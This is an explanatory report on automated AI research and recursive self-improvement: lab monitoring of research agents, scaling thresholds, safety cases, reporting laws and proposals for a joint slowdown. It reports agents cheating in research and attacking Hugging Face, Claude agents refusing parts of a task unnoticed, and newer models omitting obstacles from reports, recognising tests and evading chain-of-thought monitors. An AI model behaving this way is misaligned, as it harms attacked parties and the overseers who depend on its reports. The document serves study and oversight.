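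Pachocki writes that current training methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than those that are hard to measure. If automated research has the same bias, it could speed up safety research but still leave it further behind capability research. For example, agents might do all the work that a computer can score 10 times as fast. If that work made up 80 per cent of capability research but only 40 per cent of safety research, then by Amdahl's law capability research would go 3.6 times as fast and safety research 1.6 times. These shares are invented, and much capability research is also hard to score, but safety research would fall behind whenever a computer could score a smaller share of it.

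Chen and colleagues also warn that safety may improve more slowly than capability, because some failures may appear only when agents work for days. A lab could compensate by moving people and compute into safety. It could also have researchers focus on better tests, which Wen and colleagues see as the new bottleneck now that agents can propose and try out methods. Better tests would let agents do more of the safety work, but people would still have to decide what the tests should measure.

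### How dangerous do people think it is?

The companies closest to RSI are among those warning about it. OpenAI says it doesn't yet know how to reach aligned, full RSI safely and can't assume that safety will keep pace with capability. It still aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Pachocki goes further than OpenAI's report. He strongly expects that the current pace of progress could continue into RSI, and he worries that no one is prepared for the consequences. He thinks no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common, but also says OpenAI must focus on RSI to stay at the frontier.

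Pachocki thinks the best argument for training much smarter models quickly is that people will need them to defend against other dangerous AI. Kahn calls this circular, since the proposed answer to powerful AI is more powerful AI. The argument makes sense for a lab that can't stop its rivals, because their models will be dangerous whether or not it builds its own. It is much weaker if labs can agree to slow down together, which Pachocki also wants. The defending models would also have to be trustworthy, and he says alignment remains unsolved.

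Anthropic says alignment is what it is least certain about if full recursive self-improvement arrives. Models might be aligned and capable enough to find safety methods that people have missed, or wise enough to stop if they couldn't. Their faults might instead compound. Anthropic adds that people may not be able to build the tools needed to tell which was happening.

Others doubt that there is much to fear. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he saw no cause for concern, because AI writing more code shows that it is helpful but not that it has made a great leap. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, accused the big AI companies of joining a "hype train". These are reasonable objections to the claim that full RSI is close, and the companies have a commercial interest in making their models sound powerful. But even without full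 RSI, agents have already cheated in research and attacked another company, Hugging Face. Giansiracusa was responding to Anthropic's June essay, before that attack.

Ball takes automation very seriously but wants policymakers to avoid hysterics. He thinks AI might simply speed up AI research while bringing diminishing returns, or might transform the field in ways that people can't claim as their own work. Automated researchers might increase the yearly gain from better algorithms tenfold, double it, or raise it by only a fifth. The smallest increase would leave labs much more time to test each model, but it wouldn't make their work more visible to outsiders. Ball argues that automation justifies targeted policy action whichever outcome occurs.

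## How do labs supervise research agents, and when should they slow down?

Labs supervise research agents mainly with other AI systems, which screen the agents' actions and pass a small number of cases to people. Anthropic and OpenAI have also committed to stronger safeguards once AI reaches certain levels of research ability. In November 2026, each announced that its AI had reached one of these levels. Neither company had to stop work as a result, and Anthropic says it will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too.

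### How Anthropic monitors its agents

On Anthropic's most-used internal platform, a monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out and can block harmful ones, but it has to work quickly. A separate system reviews transcripts of the agents' work afterwards. It can detect problems the monitor may miss, such as a series of steps that look harmless individually but are harmful together, though only after the agent has taken them.

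Business Today gives Anthropic's figures for August 2026.

| Stage | Amount |
|---|---|
| Decisions by research and engineering agents | More than 1 billion in the month |
| Decisions the monitor blocked | About 1 in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in the month |
| Transcripts the later review flagged | 1 to 2 in every 1,000 |
| High-priority cases that reached people | About 50 a week |

If each of the 50 cases takes two hours to examine, two or three people can handle them all. People therefore see very little of what the agents do, and the system depends on AI to choose the right 50 cases.

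These figures can't show how much the monitor misses. Even if the agents made exactly a billion decisions and the monitor never blocked a harmless one, a good monitor and a poor one could produce the same number of blocks if more of the decisions were harmful under the poor one.

| | Good monitor, well-behaved agents | Poor monitor, badly behaved agents |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful decisions | 22,000 | 210,000 |
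| Share the monitor catches | 95% | 10% |
| Decisions blocked | About 21,000 | 21,000 |
| Harmful decisions missed | About 1,100 | 189,000 |

Some of the blocks must be false alarms, which makes the number even harder to interpret. A lab can learn more by planting harmful actions and counting how many the monitor catches. If the monitor catches all 300 planted actions, the lab can be fairly confident that it misses fewer than 1 per cent of actions of that kind. The test is much weaker evidence that the monitor would catch an agent that finds a way of causing harm nobody thought to plant.

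Anthropic has disclosed failures that its routine checks didn't catch. Webull reports that Claude agents refused to do parts of a task and that nobody noticed until a manual review three days later. A monitor that screens actions may miss what an agent leaves undone, which in automated research could be a safety test. In another case, people used models without the required safeguards against biological risks. Anthropic fixed the problem and found no evidence of misuse, but acknowledged that similar gaps could exist elsewhere.

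### How much goes to safety

In Anthropic's sample week in July, safety work received about 6 per cent of all compute for AI R&D but 12 per cent of the compute for AI-run research, so its share of the rest was presumably below 6 per cent. One reason may be that safety researchers use agents heavily but need fewer large training runs.

The 6 per cent alone doesn't show that Anthropic neglects safety, since, as the company points out, some safety research depends more on human expertise than on compute. A single week's figure also can't show whether the share is rising or falling, which matters more if capability research is speeding up.

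OpenAI's November figure, a 77 per cent rise since January in the workweeks its staff documented in safety and alignment, has the opposite weakness, because it shows growth but not safety's share of all work. If safety began with 1,000 workweeks and everything else with 9,000, and everything else grew by 30 per cent, safety's share would rise only from 10 to 13 per cent. Some of the growth may also come from changes in how people describe their work. After the Hugging Face attack, a researcher securing a training environment had more reason to call that work safety.

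Neither company's figure shows whether the extra effort found or fixed more faults. To show this, a lab would have to publish results such as how many planted faults its tests catch and how long it takes to fix a fault.

### Anthropic's threshold of two years' progress in one

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets a capability threshold for automated R&D, at which the company plans stronger safeguards. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways Anthropic can reach it. The company could have a model able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or it could "observe or expect" AI to double the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much as two would have before.

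The doubling counts only under these conditions:

- the pace is double both what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help;
- AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase, rather than more staff or compute;
- the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.

Doubling researchers' productivity is not enough, because other bottlenecks can keep the lab's progress from doubling too.

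Anthropic's public position changed quickly, mostly in the documents for its stock-market listing.

| Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|
| Risk report, August 2026 | Progress was faster, but by less than a factor of 2 |
| Prospectus, 26 October | Anthropic might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
| Amended prospectus, 2 November | This had already happened in the past, and Anthropic might "imminently" meet the threshold |
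| System card for Claude Mythos 5.2, 9 November | This model did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain |
| Second amendment, 10 November | Anthropic had met the threshold |

The last two entries are compatible because the system card assesses one model, while Anthropic based the later determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models.

The change since August is also smaller than it looks. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the central estimate of the overall factor in the private version of the August report was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the factor exceeded 2. Zinner adds that most of the METR and Anthropic researchers involved leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by 15 July.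 thezvi reports that by November, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought it had, based on her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy.

Labs have good reason to consider expected progress as well as measured progress. Benchmark scores reflect how fast a lab was improving when it built its latest models, not how fast it is improving now. If the pace doubles every six months and the evidence arrives four months late, the pace will already be about 3.2 times its starting level when the data show that it has doubled. A lab that waits for the data to confirm a doubling will start preparing too late.

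Some measures are available much sooner but are harder to interpret. Anthropic's engineers added, on average, more than 45 times as much code per day in the three months to September as in 2024, according to Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026). In the previous quarter, the typical engineer added 8 times as much as in 2024. The two figures may not be comparable, since a few very heavy users can raise an average, and neither measures how much the models improved.

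When a lab relies on expectations, outsiders can't check them. METR says Anthropic's redactions prevented it from describing forecasts for future models, among other material. Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. The public knows that the company considers the threshold met, but has little of the evidence behind that judgement.

### What Anthropic has to do now

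Anthropic's policy does not require it to stop at this threshold. The first version, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause development if its models outran its ability to keep them safe. Anthropic has since dropped that commitment, as Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* complains. The current policy sets out what the company plans to do by the time it reaches the threshold:

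- record all critical AI development work, and use AI to search the records for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or models;
- carry out ambitious security research;
- assess models' alignment systematically, by studying their internal workings and by trying to provoke bad behaviour;
- get better at finding jailbreaks than all the outside participants in its established bug-bounty programmes combined;
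- report its progress and have outsiders review the reports.

Anthropic calls the first of these an "eyes on everything" state. Its monitoring in August achieved part of this, but the published figures cover only its most-used platform. They don't show how well Anthropic supervises work done elsewhere, including decisions its staff make without agents.

The policy also makes more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. Readers who confuse these with the company's own plans could easily overestimate what the crossing obliges Anthropic to do.

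On 10 November Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. According to ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish had promised on 5 November that a report would follow within weeks, covering the company's compliance with its policy and new safety and security measures. 80,000 Hours wants Anthropic to carry out its plans in full, including security strong enough to stop the world's best-resourced hackers. Announcing that it had met the threshold before finishing the preparations is better than staying silent, but the policy was meant to ensure that serious measures were in place by then.

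Anthropic told investors that even if Claude becomes technically able to build successive frontier models with full autonomy and no meaningful human oversight or understanding, the company doesn't expect to be able to use it this way safely. Infobae reports that Anthropic is considering changing its policy to keep people in charge of developing frontier models.

That caution conflicts with the commercial pressure described in the same prospectus. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, concludes that Anthropic's core business plan is to automate AI development and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). A company can pursue automation and still keep people in charge, but it will be tempted to relax human control whenever a rival gains by doing so.

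### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI sets its thresholds in its Preparedness Framework. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches the High level for AI self-improvement when it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. The Critical level means fully automated AI research. A model could reach it by being a superhuman research scientist, or by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustaining that pace for several months.

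That version requires strong security controls at High. At Critical, OpenAI has to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic's threshold, a doubling of the pace of progress, lies between High and Critical. A lab progressing at three times its earlier pace would have passed Anthropic's threshold, but not the fivefold pace in OpenAI's definition of Critical.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a chapter on AI self-improvement. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that Astra is rated High and Sol is rated below that level. OpenAI calls Astra its first *externally released* model to reach High, so an internal model may have reached that level earlier.

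In a poll that closely matches the definition of High, 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers preferred the latest internal model to a mid-career engineer with a 2024 model. But a researcher may prefer an assistant that is available at any hour and needs no meetings, even if a human engineer would notice more mistakes.

OpenAI says it responded to the crossing by applying its strongest safeguards yet to the new models and strengthening its internal security, but outsiders can't inspect most of this. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz gives the company credit for admitting that the model is High, but doesn't expect the safeguards to be enough when they matter most.

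OpenAI's own test results give his doubts some support. Both new models behaved about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. In some tests, it was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts.

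These faults are especially awkward in a research agent, because a manager who reads that an experiment succeeded needs to know about any obstacle the agent worked around. Mowshowitz predicts that reading models' reasoning will soon have little value where it matters most, although he thinks monitors that see both reasoning and actions can still catch some sabotage. The results suggest that a lab should retest its monitors with every new model, because the catch rate measured on the previous model may be too high for the new one. They come from only some of the tests, so they don't show that the monitors have stopped working.

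### What happened when OpenAI restricted one model

OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack shows how hard it is to slow a lab by restricting one model. The company restricted the service in which it trained agents and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, but other research continued. Between 20 July and 6 August, most reinforcement learning on Astra-class models was meant to test safety and security improvements.

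In August, OpenAI moved Astra to more secure research environments. Over the following week, about 85 per cent of the chips freed from Astra-class reinforcement learning went to other models. OpenAI says this fits its researchers' reports that people found other uses for chips they could no longer use on Astra.

The figures cover one week and one kind of training, and count chips rather than discoveries. The restriction was meant to make work on Astra more secure, not to reduce total research, so the shift doesn't mean the restriction failed. Still, a pause meant to slow AI progress would need broader limits.

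| What the lab limits | Work that can continue |
|---|---|
| One model | Training and experiments on other models |
| The largest training runs | Smaller experiments that improve the next large run |
| All research training | Agents that write code, analyse old results and plan experiments |
| All compute for research, including agents | Research that people do without it |

The second row matters because methods keep improving while the chips for the largest run sit idle or are used for other work. If better algorithms triple efficiency every year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, three months of continued research would make the next run of the same size about 1.3 times as effective. At the sixfold rate that Chan, Winter and colleagues use, it would be almost 1.6 times as effective. The first model trained after a pause could therefore be a larger jump from the previous one than it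 would have been without the pause.

A pause on large runs would still give people three months to test existing models. The pause would help most if the lab gave the freed chips to safety research instead of letting teams compete for them. OpenAI similarly concludes that discussions about the pace of AI should cover how labs use any compute freed by new controls.

### Outside evaluators

Anthropic plans to embed independent evaluators in the company as part of its proposals for slowing AI development. McCandlish argues that better access helps reviewers understand what is happening and point out problems. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic support this argument, since METR found that the public risk report understated the acceleration.

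Anthropic's redactions show why access isn't enough. McCandlish is concerned that the details could show rivals how to go faster, which is a serious reason to keep some of them private, but Anthropic chose which ones to withhold while it was the company under review.

A better arrangement would let a second independent group see the redacted material and judge whether the redactions were justified. Evaluators also need to see forecasts, because Anthropic now bases its threshold on them. And they need someone who can act on their warnings, because evaluators who can only report failing safeguards can't stop a training run.

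### Safety cases before training

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular activity is safe enough. The idea comes from industries such as nuclear power, where an operator has to make the case before starting. Applied to AI, it would reverse the usual burden of proof, because a lab would have to show that a training run is acceptably safe before starting it, rather than stop when somebody finds a danger.

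The two main arguments a lab can make are that the model isn't capable of causing serious harm, and that the lab's controls would prevent the harm even if the model tried to cause it. The first argument gets weaker as models improve. After models have attacked real companies, a lab needs the second argument, supported by evidence such as tests in which skilled people try to break out of the training environment.

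The main difficulty is that a lab can't test a model before it exists, so it has to rely on evidence from smaller models and earlier versions. OpenAI's researchers say their large training runs sometimes surprise them. One answer is to renew the safety case at several points during training. OpenAI has moved in this direction by requiring stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, though its report doesn't say how strong the evidence has to be or whether anyone outside the company reviews it.

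For automated research, the safety case should also cover what the new model will be allowed to do inside the lab, because a model safe enough to answer customers' questions may not be safe enough to write the training code for its successor.

### Reporting, and what the law requires

OpenAI wants the law to require companies to publicly track their progress towards RSI. It plans to keep publishing such information "even without such a requirement", which implies that it had no such legal duty in September 2026. *When AI Builds AI*, by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, found that evidence on the subject depended almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases from companies. It also mentions some early laws on transparency in frontier AI.

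California's frontier AI law, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. This covers some dangers of automated research, but the law doesn't require labs to report how much of their research AI does or how much faster their models are improving. The Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves, according to ETV Bharat.

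A reporting law would need common measures. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures of the extent of automation and its effects on AI progress and oversight. One is the share of R&D spending that goes to capital, such as chips, rather than to people. If a lab spends $80 million on chips and $20 million on staff, the share is 80 per cent. A rise could mean that agents are replacing researchers, but it could also mean that the lab is running bigger experiments or paying more for chips, so a regulator would need other measures too. The proposed measures also cover whether automation speeds up capability research more than safety research, and whether people can still oversee the work.

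The main objections to mandatory reporting are that labs may manipulate the numbers and that reports may reveal useful details to rivals. A lab that must report how many agents it runs could change what it counts as an agent. Random audits would make this harder. Secrecy is a better reason to limit what becomes public than to have no reporting at all, because the law could require labs to publish broad trends and give regulators the details in confidence.

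Reporting also can't make a lab act. It would be more useful if the law specified what must happen when a reported figure crosses a set level.

### What should trigger a slowdown

OpenAI says it will respond to an unacceptable safety risk, including by slowing or stopping development, but the company decides what is unacceptable while under commercial pressure. A rule set in advance would be harder to reinterpret. OpenAI's pause in July also came after the agents had done the damage.

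It would be sensible for a lab to slow down when its monitoring system fails. For example, it could require the monitor to catch at least 99 per cent of planted harmful actions, and restrict its agents' access whenever a new model brings the rate below that. A lab could also bar a model from helping to build its successor until tests of that model are complete, so that faster training couldn't reduce the time for finding faults. The lab would still need outsiders to check that the planted actions were realistic and the tests thorough.

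Such triggers would slow only the lab that adopted them. That lab may recover some of the lost time by avoiding disruptions like the one OpenAI suffered in July, but probably not all of it. This is why some companies and researchers want a slowdown that covers everyone.

### A joint slowdown and its opponents

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on frontier labs to slow down together. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump disagreed. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's prospectus that the company will accept embedded evaluators on its own, but will take the other steps only if the industry does too. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* reports that Anthropic's founders acknowledged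 to investors that developing AI safely might require slowing the growth of its capabilities, especially when AI itself is driving that growth.

The condition makes sense if a careful company that falls behind loses its influence over how others develop AI. But every lab can make the same argument, so all of them may continue at full speed while supporting a slowdown. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* points out that OpenAI published his warning on the same day as its September figures on accelerating research, three days after releasing GPT-6 Astra.

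More than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies have signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately pace automated AI development. Transformer reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, which asks for less than an immediate pause. According to The Decoder, Anthropic similarly wants the world to have the option of pausing. People who disagree about slowing AI development now can still agree that governments and labs should be able to slow it later.

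Verification would be difficult. A lab's research agents can run on the same kind of chips that serve its customers, so measuring a data centre's electricity use wouldn't reveal a breach. Suppose a lab uses 20 per cent of its compute for research and the rest for customers. If it secretly raised the research share to 25 per cent, its research compute would grow by a quarter, but its electricity use would hardly change. Inspectors would need to know what the chips were doing, which would probably require access to the lab's records. Embedded evaluators could check those records, but every major lab would have to accept them, including labs in countries that distrust each other.

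Opponents can argue that a slowdown would delay medical and economic benefits, favour any company or country that cheated or refused to take part, and perhaps protect the leading labs from competition. Some opponents have a financial interest, such as Nvidia, which sells chips that labs would have less reason to buy during a slowdown. The arguments about cheating and refusal are the strongest, because nobody has yet demonstrated a reliable way to verify a limit on research compute. They count against signing a binding agreement today, but also give a reason to develop better verification.
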